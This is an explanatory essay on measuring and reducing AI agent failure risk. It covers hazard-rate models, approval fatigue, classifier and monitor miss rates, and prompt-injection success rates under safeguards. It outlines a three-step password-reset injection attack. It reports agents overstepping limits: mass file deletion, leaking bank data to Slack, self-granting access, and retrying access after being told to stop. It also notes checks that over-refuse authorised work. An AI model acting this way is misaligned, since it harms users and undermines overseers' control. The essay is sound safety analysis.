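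The failure rate on these tasks doesn't measure how often an agent causes harm. An agent that writes broken code has usually just wasted some time, while one that completes its task may have deleted something valuable along the way. A time horizon is therefore not a sound basis for calculating the failure rate $p$ for a mailbox. The comparison is still useful because it shows how wrong a calculation can be when it applies one rate to different tasks.

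### Declining hazards or different tasks

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of $t$ minutes and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and declines if $\kappa$ is below 1. The estimated $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

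This persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord gives 0.6 as a typical $\kappa$. With that value, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a $\kappa$ similar to other models', since the wide gap between its two horizons suggested a lower one.

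A mixture of tasks could produce a declining hazard curve even if the hazard stayed constant within each task, as Ord suggested in a 2025 footnote. The decline therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent becomes more dependable after the early part of a task.

Suppose a quarter of tasks at every length are hard for the agent, with a 50% horizon of 16 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a 50% horizon of 494 minutes. The hazard is constant within each kind. At 27 minutes, the agent completes about 31% of the hard tasks and 96% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. At 289 minutes, it completes almost none of the hard tasks and 67% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. These invented figures reproduce both of METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5. The overall hazard appears to decline because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones.

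Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. METR's usual type of curve is always compatible with a mixture of constant hazards if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. A hazard that rises during each task could also produce the same curve, so the curve can't show how the hazard changes during a task.

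In the invented example, two runs of a 27-minute task both succeed 72% of the time, compared with 64% (80% × 80%) if the runs were independent. The rate is higher because a task that went well once is probably an easy one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong" and allow for a correlation between runs of the same task. Zhao cites their finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

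Repeated runs can also be used to test whether the hazard changes during a task. If it stays constant, two 27-minute runs should both succeed as often as one 54-minute run does. If it declines, the long run should succeed more often. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a decline. In METR's older data, the results for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising hazard, but in the newer data the result depended on whether METR had measured or estimated the human times. The test also assumes that a longer task is like a shorter one continued, which METR's data can't confirm.

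There is good evidence that failures concentrate in certain tasks, but much weaker evidence about what happens during a task. For routine work on a mailbox, the more serious gap is in the evidence on short tasks, where agents rarely fail. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fitted the data about equally well, but according to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell such curves apart where failures are rare. Until someone runs that many, we can't use time horizons to estimate how often an agent will fail at a job that takes a person two minutes.

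### Forecasting from the worst test cases

If a few unusual requests cause most failures, a test of several hundred requests may include none of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk from requests a test missed by looking at how quickly results worsen among the test's worst cases.

1. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a harmless answer today might get a harmful one once in 100,000 attempts, and an ordinary pass-or-fail test would miss that.
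2. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities. The average query is of little use here, because most of the risk comes from the extremes.
3. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.
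4. They fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.
5. They simulate a deployment by drawing a probability for each of its queries, using the forecast for the extreme ones, and calculate the chance of at least one failure with the accumulation formula for unequal rates.

The line can be steep. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a one in 100 million probability of failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Extending the line gives one in 100 for the worst query in 10,000, and one in ten for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but users sending millions of queries would soon run into some.

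Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten.

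They also compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The simpler method underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release something unsafe. Their method also did better in a second set of tests, in which models with different standing instructions answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error for the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

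If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, 1% might mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. That range is narrow enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one but too wide to set a precise limit. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest. They assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who adapt or users who start giving the agent new kinds of work. Deployments in the experiments went up to only 1,000 times as many queries as the tests.

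Applying the method to an agent with account access would be harder. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model's output probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it. An agent usually fails over several tool calls, so a tester would have to run each request many times, and 500 runs would rarely include a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. A company could still borrow the basic idea by running a few hundred past requests several times each in a copy of an account, then using most of its remaining runs on the requests that went worst.

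### Failures shared across users

Failures can also cluster in time. Millions of agents may run on the same version of a model and use the same connector, the software that passes their tool calls to a mail service. If an update to the connector makes its archive command delete messages permanently, every user whose agent archives something that day may lose mail. Text injected into one popular page can also reach many accounts at once.

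A provider might have 100,000 accounts, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failure on any given day. The failures might be unrelated, or they might all come from a shared fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 and hits a random tenth of the accounts. Each account's daily chance of failure is the same in both cases.

| | Unrelated failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
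| One user's chance of a failure in a year | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Chance of a year with no failures at all | Practically zero | 69% |
| Worst day in a typical year | About 20 failures | None |
| Worst day in a bad year | About 25 failures | 10,000 failures |

An individual user choosing permissions can use the same 3.6% whether or not failures cluster, although recovering lost mail may take longer when 10,000 people need help on the same day. But if failures cluster, a provider's support team that could easily handle 20 cases a day would be idle in most years and overwhelmed in the others. A company that gives the agent to all its staff has a similar problem, because so many employees could be affected at once that the rest couldn't cover for them.

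Even a slight connection between accounts has a large effect when there are many of them. With $N$ accounts, a failure probability of $p$ each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the variance of the daily total is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

For the 100,000 accounts, a correlation of only 0.001 multiplies the variance by about 100. The average stays at 10 failures a day, but the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, rises from about 3 to about 32.

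Comparing a few accounts would not reveal a correlation of 0.001, and even much larger correlations are hard to detect. Zhao looked for extra correlation between test runs that METR had started at about the same time, because they might share an infrastructure problem. The estimates were close to zero, but simulations showed that the test would detect a true correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time.

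Shared faults also limit what a provider can learn from its own clean record. At 50 actions a day, 100,000 accounts produce 450 million actions in 90 days. If none of those actions failed and failures were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 150 million. But a shared fault had only 90 days on which to appear, so the upper bound for such a fault is about 3.3% a day, or one a month, no matter how many users the provider adds.

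## Human approval and automated checks

If nobody can show that an agent's failure rate is low enough, its actions can still go through a check before they take effect. The check might be a person who clicks "approve" or a program that inspects each tool call. Either one acts as a filter, which stops some harmful actions and lets the rest through. The miss rate, $m$, is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. If the agent's failure rate per action is $p$, the rate that remains is

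$$p \times m$$

An agent that takes 18,250 actions a year, with a failure rate of one in 10,000, has an 84% chance of at least one failure in a year. A check that misses 10% of harmful actions lowers the failure rate to one in 100,000 and the yearly chance of a failure to 17%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a check that misses no more than about one harmful action in 180.

### When two checks miss the same things

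Two checks in a row leave a failure rate of $p \times m_1 \times m_2$, but only if they miss different things. The second check has to deal with the actions that got past the first, and those are often the ones that look most harmless. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, the share of harmful actions that gets past both is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, and if the misses have a correlation of 0.1, 1.9% do. If each check misses only 1%, the same correlation raises the share that gets past both from 0.01% to 0.11%, about eleven times as much. A slight correlation therefore raises this share by a larger factor when the checks miss less.

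Even with one check, $p \times m$ is accurate only if the check catches this agent's failures as often as it catches harmful actions in general. *SEAM* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this when the same model both acts and checks. The researchers gave agents harmful computer tasks and separately asked the model whether to stop or proceed on each task. In one of five configurations, the model answered "proceed" on only 12 of 445 harmful tasks, a miss rate of 2.7%. The agent carried out the harmful action on 78 tasks, including 9 of those 12. The check would therefore have missed 11.5% of the harm the agent actually did, about four times the overall miss rate.

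Nine tasks is a small number, but in all five configurations the agents were more likely to act on tasks they would have passed as reviewers. Review would still have stopped 69 of the 78 harmful actions, even though the reviewer was the same model that was about to carry them out.

### A hundred false warnings for each real one

Checks also stop harmless actions. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that a check flags. As with the errors in judging test runs, if one action in 10,000 is harmful and $f$ is 1%, even a check that misses nothing gives about 100 false warnings for each real one. A warning then has about a 1% chance of being right. In general, the share of warnings that are real is

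$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

When harmful actions are rare, this fraction depends almost entirely on $p$ and $f$. As the agent becomes safer, a larger share of the warnings is false. At a failure rate of one in a million, there would be 10,000 false warnings for each real one.

At 50 actions a day, the user would get a false warning every two days and a real one about every 200 days. By the time the real one arrived, they would have dismissed about 100 false ones and probably wouldn't read it carefully. In the extreme case, where a person must approve every action, the false-alarm rate is 100%, and the user sees 9,999 prompts for harmless actions for each prompt for a harmful one.

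### Approving by habit

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts before auto mode, the automated check described below. By August 2026 the share was 97%. A careful person would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them were safe, so these rates don't show that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, which is better evidence of fatigue.

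Anthropic also tested people, using 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so the miss rate was 86%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

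The testers worked in someone else's test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them, and people are probably more careful with their own files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic was also about to replace manual approval, which gave it a commercial reason to want manual approval to look bad. But these problems would have to have distorted the 13.6% figure a great deal for the true rate to be reassuring.

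Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The published counts imply that the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If reviewers like these testers had checked everything auto mode let through, the miss rate would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Reviewers who examine the work can also make mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in hidden ways. They were often very confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests can lead people to approve by reflex, and warns that this can go on for a long time before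 a failure gets through.

Asking a human to approve more actions could let more harm through if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action at first, then the catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the decline began after 25 reviews, sending every action for approval let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through.

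As Turan says, this follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. Also, two thirds of the actions were dangerous, a much higher share than in an ordinary mailbox. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% supports the assumption in a general way. In the earlier example of 50 daily actions, the five that send or delete something account for 91% of expected failures. If an approver catches 17% of harmful actions when asked about only those five and 5% when asked about all 50, asking about the five prevents about 15% of expected failures, and asking about all 50 prevents 5%.

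### Three ways to supervise the same day

The scripted day in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* was part of an experiment on how people without a software background use different permission systems. Its author, Ting Yan, analysed 113 participants in the United States. They all supervised the same simulated agent through 18 actions, 11 that the day's tasks required and 7 that were overreach. They used one of three designs:

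- With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant.
- With standing rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
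|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach that went ahead | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 60.4% (148 of 245) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even when participants had to approve every action, they allowed about 40% of the actions that overreached. They most often allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Many people might welcome such a call, so counting it as a miss is a little harsh, but the miss rate is still 32% without it. More than a third let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same number let it read their private messages. Participants also refused about 6% of the actions that the day's tasks required.

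Under automated review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants. Referral prevents an action only if the person rejects it, and the participants approved 46% of these actions.

Standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

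If the more cautious participants chose "never", the less cautious ones were left to answer the prompts, which could explain part of the high approval rate there. It could not explain the 60.4%, which also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan had also asked participants about similar actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the matching action, and in 24 of those they approved it.

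Fatigue is a poor explanation, because the people with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved each action. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so they couldn't judge from that feeling how much overreach they had let through.

The rules also covered broad categories. "Never delete anything" would have stopped the agent from deleting a duplicate itinerary that the user wanted gone. The breadth of the rules doesn't explain the choices about private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without blocking anything the user wanted, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know in advance that every action would be overreach, and may have thought it sensible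 to keep the choice open.

The simulated day can't give a miss rate for real life because no one's money or messages were at stake, and the average session lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show habits that develop over months. Overreach also made up 39% of the actions, far more than in most people's real use. People would probably be more careful with real stakes but less careful when failures are rare. The comparison between the designs is more trustworthy than the 40% figure, although Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after the random assignment. Among the 94 participants from the original assignment, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points.

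Standing rules require each action to be assigned to a category. In the experiment, Yan did this by hand. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 tools by their names and descriptions, and a simulated "never" rule then failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. A deletion tool in the wrong category could get past the rule every time the agent used it.

### Auto mode

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, is now the default mode for Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic says it has two parts. A probe scans what the tools return, such as files and web pages, and adds a warning to the agent's input if something looks like an injected instruction. A classifier, another language model, then judges the actions the agent proposes.

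The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't influence the classifier to approve something harmful. It left out the tools' output because that output could contain instructions from outsiders. As a result, if the user never named a particular computing job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

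Actions that can't change anything skip the classifier, as do some routine ones that the user can review afterwards. The classifier checks the rest in up to two stages. The first is fast and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reasons at more length about any action the first one flags.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
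| Misses, in 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, in 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the first stage alone would give about 910 false alarms for each harmful action it stopped. Both stages together would give about 48. Anthropic accepted more missed harmful actions in order to reduce false alarms, which seems reasonable because people would otherwise switch the check off.

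Auto mode also makes each false alarm less disruptive to the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, though it may ask the user for permission instead. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent that takes 18,250 actions a year would have 73 wrongly blocked, and it would resolve most of those by trying another approach, without involving the user.

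The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for overreach of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier might be worse at spotting.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up some work, and the classifier might treat this as permission for an irreversible step the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It describes the 17% miss rate as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review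 high-stakes changes themselves.

### When the request leaves room for doubt

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this kind of judgement. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests that make the user's goal clear but not how far the agent may go or how much it may put at risk. In trying to carry them out, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

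Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the 253 actions were of a kind that skips the classifier. But even among the 160 actions it inspected, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. It blocked about 30% of the harmful actions and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these requests a block indicated almost nothing about whether the user had authorised the action.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since their paper was published in April 2026. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, which is a different problem from uncertainty about what a user has agreed to.

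Other checks err in the opposite direction, by holding up work that should go ahead. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests whether models make the right decision just before an agent takes an action at work, and it counts unnecessary referrals to a person as errors. According to *DelegationBench* (2026), the models tested in *SteerBench-Work* held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

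The next table applies the different miss rates to an agent that takes 18,250 actions a year, one in 10,000 of them harmful. The last column shows how much the choice of test matters, but it doesn't predict results for an agent working in a mailbox, because most of the rates come from coding tasks.

| Check | Test | Miss rate | Chance of at least one failure a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 84% |
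| Person | Anthropic's paid testers, one dangerous command each | 86% | 79% |
| Person | Yan's simulated day, approving each action | 40% | 52% |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous requests in AmPermBench | 81% | 77% |
| Auto mode | Overreach in employees' sessions | 17% | 27% |
| Auto mode | The same dangerous commands as the paid testers | 11% | 18% |

None of these checks comes near the miss rate of one in 180 that would bring this agent's yearly risk down to 1%. An organisation can measure the miss rate on its own work only if it has a record of what its agents do. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 people responsible for IT and security. Seventy percent said their organisations let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.

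### What added safeguards do against attacks

The system card for Claude Opus 5 has enough data to estimate a miss rate for prompt injection. Anthropic ran the same scenarios with and without safeguards, and dividing the attack success rate with safeguards by the rate without them gives the share of working attacks that remained. The coding and computer-use tests used only the probe, while the browser test used auto mode, which combines the probe with the classifier. All the models below used extended thinking.

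| Test | Model | Successful attempts without safeguard | With safeguard | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probe | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 91% |
| Computer use, probe | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 46% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 72% |
| Browser, auto mode | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 0.25% |

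The probe's effect varies widely. It cut successful coding attacks on Claude Opus 5 by about two thirds, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4. It made hardly any difference with Mythos 5. When Opus 5 used a computer without extended thinking, the success rate was slightly higher with the probe (0.43%) than without it (0.39%), but the difference was one success in 2,800 attempts and is not meaningful.

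Auto mode did far better in the browser test. About 406 of the 1,290 injection attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. This is the best result for any check discussed here, but it applies only to injected instructions, not to an agent's own mistakes.

According to the system card, the two parts of auto mode "fail independently", because the probe inspects what comes in and the classifier inspects what the agent is about to do. An attack does have to get past both, and the classifier never receives the text that misled the agent, which removes one obvious reason for both to fail together. But $m_1 \times m_2$ requires a stronger kind of independence, in which the attacks that the probe misses are no harder for the classifier to catch than any others. If a harmful action looks like ordinary work, the probe may not flag the text behind it and the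 classifier may not flag the action.

The browser results don't show whether the probe and the classifier miss attacks independently. If they were independent and equally good, each would have to miss about 5% of attacks to leave 0.25%. In the other tests, the probe failed to stop between 30% and 91% of attacks, so either it works much better in a browser or the classifier accounted for most of the reduction. To test for independence, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks with the probe alone and with the classifier alone, then compare the product of the two miss rates with the miss rate for both together.

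Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 prompt injections on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Willison, who worries more about these attacks than about accidental damage, calls such claims big and says he would love to believe them. But even without extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

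The same test is more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because more attacks succeeded against that model without a check. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. The reviewer failed to stop about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

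## Limiting the damage from one failure

When a harmful action gets past every check, the size of the loss depends on what the agent's credentials let it access. An agent that chooses the wrong folder might waste ten seconds of the user's time, or it might erase years of mail if it has permission to delete messages.

### What sets the cost

An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects within a known time. In a mailbox, labelling and archiving stay reversible indefinitely. Moving a message to the trash is reversible until the service empties the trash. Gmail deletes trashed messages after 30 days, so a user who notices the mistake two months later can't recover the message. Nobody can undo a sent email, because the recipient has a copy.

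Other actions can be reversed only if somebody else cooperates. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes an agent that booked a restaurant table for its user, Annica Benning, despite having information that she already had plans that evening. The restaurant agreed to waive its no-show fee of $50 a head, but it could have refused.

Speed and reach determine how many items a failure affects. Suppose an agent damages $v$ items per second, the user takes $T$ seconds to stop it, and its credentials reach $N$ items. The number affected is

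$$\min(vT,\;N)$$

A person who deletes one message a second and notices the mistake after ten seconds has lost ten messages. An agent can use one command to delete everything a search returns, and then the loss depends only on $N$. One action can also affect future messages. If an agent creates a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outsider, the rule copies every new message until somebody finds it.

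Password resets extend the reach of a mailbox failure to other accounts. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, gives this reason in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* for being especially careful with email. An attacker could take over an account in three steps:

1. The attacker enters the victim's address on a shop's "forgot password" page.
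2. The shop emails the victim a link for choosing a new password.
3. The attacker emails the agent, asking it to forward the link and delete the original.

*Agentic Email* quotes a mock message by Simon Willison that makes nearly the same request. Deleting the original helps the attacker because it leaves the user with no sign that anyone asked for a reset.

Some agents use the mailbox similarly for legitimate sign-ins. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, when a website emails a one-time code, the agent can read it from a connected Gmail or Outlook account. This saves the user a step, but the code no longer shows that a person is present. A user can reduce the danger by having banks and other important services send reset emails to a second address that the agent can't read.

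### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer claimed on Reddit that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of their working files in 103 seconds. The post was the only first-hand account, and it has since disappeared, so TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* treats the deletion as an allegation.

TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that the developer had asked for 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the computer, in this case to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, its cleanup followed the junctions and deleted live files.

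The cleanup removed about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were meant to be deleted. It removed about 540 files a second, so a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost thousands. The instruction to leave the originals alone didn't help, because the agent apparently didn't recognise that it was deleting them. If the operating system had let the agent read the live files but not change them, the same mistake would have produced error messages instead of deleting those files.

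The loss was hard to reverse because the project's history was on the same computer. The developer used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, but the cleanup also destroyed the stored versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) distinguishes a Git repository from an independent backup, which a command on the developer's computer would not have affected.

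Claude Code's own undo feature probably wouldn't have helped either. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, which cites the official documentation, the feature covers changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not files it deletes, moves or copies through the command line. Someone who relies on an undo feature should check which kinds of action it covers.

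Even a test of safeguards can do damage if it runs on files that matter. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports one such case. It would have been better to run the test in a folder the developer didn't need.

### A bank balance in the company Slack

Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, had two agents on SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. "Personal CFO" had read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" was connected to his company's Slack. In early October 2026, a report with his balances, construction costs and recurring bills appeared in a Slack channel for the company's executives. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac's post on X, where he wrote that the agent had posted it "As me."

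The bank connection worked as promised. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) describes it as read-only and says Grok never receives the user's bank password. No one could have used it to move Mac's money. But read-only access still lets an agent learn private information, and the bank can't control where that information goes afterward.

Published accounts differ on how the report reached Slack. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and quotes Mac as saying that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, citing the German outlet t3n, reports that the two agents could communicate, and that the one with Slack access considered the executive channel a sensible place for a report from a "CFO". In that account, Mac complains that nobody had asked for the post. Both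 accounts could be partly true, since a vague instruction to one agent might have led the other to post the report.

Under either explanation, information from the personal agent could reach the work agent. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer. According to Composio's *A Guide to Grok Bot*, all of a user's agents on the service share files, browser sessions and command-line credentials. Mac thought he had kept personal and work matters apart. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* may encourage that belief, because it recommends a separate agent for work with a distinct "approval boundary", although it also describes the shared computer.

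Reading a bank balance and posting to Slack were each reasonable permissions, but the harm came from combining them, which gave bank data a route to Slack. An agent that can read three private sources and send through three channels has nine such routes. Connecting a fourth source adds three more, although the user approves only one new permission. The approval screen for a single connection can't show this risk because the risk depends on everything else the user has connected.

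### Read-only and draft-only access

Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting, sending or changing anything in the mailbox, but it doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can also use the web. An agent could put the text of an email into the address of a page it requests, and the page's owner could read it in the server's records. *Agentic Email* describes a stricter arrangement in which the agent can only read mail and has no internet connection. The agent writes its proposed replies to a plain text file, where nobody can hide instructions in the formatting, and a person reviews them.

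The user then has to send every reply. In the earlier example of four emails a day, spending 30 seconds on each takes about 12 hours a year. The agent also can't confirm a meeting while the user is asleep. Mistakes the user misses in the drafts still get sent, and the user can develop the habit of approving without reading here too.

Draft-only access can be hard to grant. Google's documentation for Gmail lists these permissions for outside software, among others:

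| Permission | Read received mail | Send | Move received mail to trash | Delete it permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Send | No | Yes | No | No |
| Compose | No | Yes | No | No |
| Modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Gmail, the permission that lets software create drafts also lets it send them. To limit an agent to drafts, someone has to put a small program between it and Gmail. The program holds the access token and offers the agent a "save draft" command but no "send" command. If the agent can read the token from a file on the same computer, it can get around the program.

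### Narrow and expiring credentials

A credential can be narrower than any of Gmail's categories. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself.

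Vuppala proposes giving the agent permission for one action on one named item. The user sees exactly what the agent will submit and confirms it. The permission works once and expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the confirmation that the action went through gets lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original result instead of acting twice, which would also prevent the duplicate reply to Maria. Another part of the system enforces these limits, so they apply whether the agent acts because of a deadline, an injection or its own reasoning.

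For email, such a permission might cover sending one particular text to one address within the next hour. This would limit the damage from a failure to a single message. But the user would have to confirm every message, so these permissions make more sense for rare, high-stakes actions than for everyday replies.

Credential expiry is useful on its own against agents that work when nobody expects them to. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands* relays findings by NewCore, which sells a gateway for controlling agents' connections. Over five days, agents on two employees' laptops made 31 unrequested attempts to reach calendars, email, Slack and GitHub, some of them at night. One employee told the agent four times to stop, but it later tried again. Grok Bot's support staff said the agent is designed to check connected services for tasks. An expired credential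 would have blocked the night-time requests however the agent interpreted its instructions.

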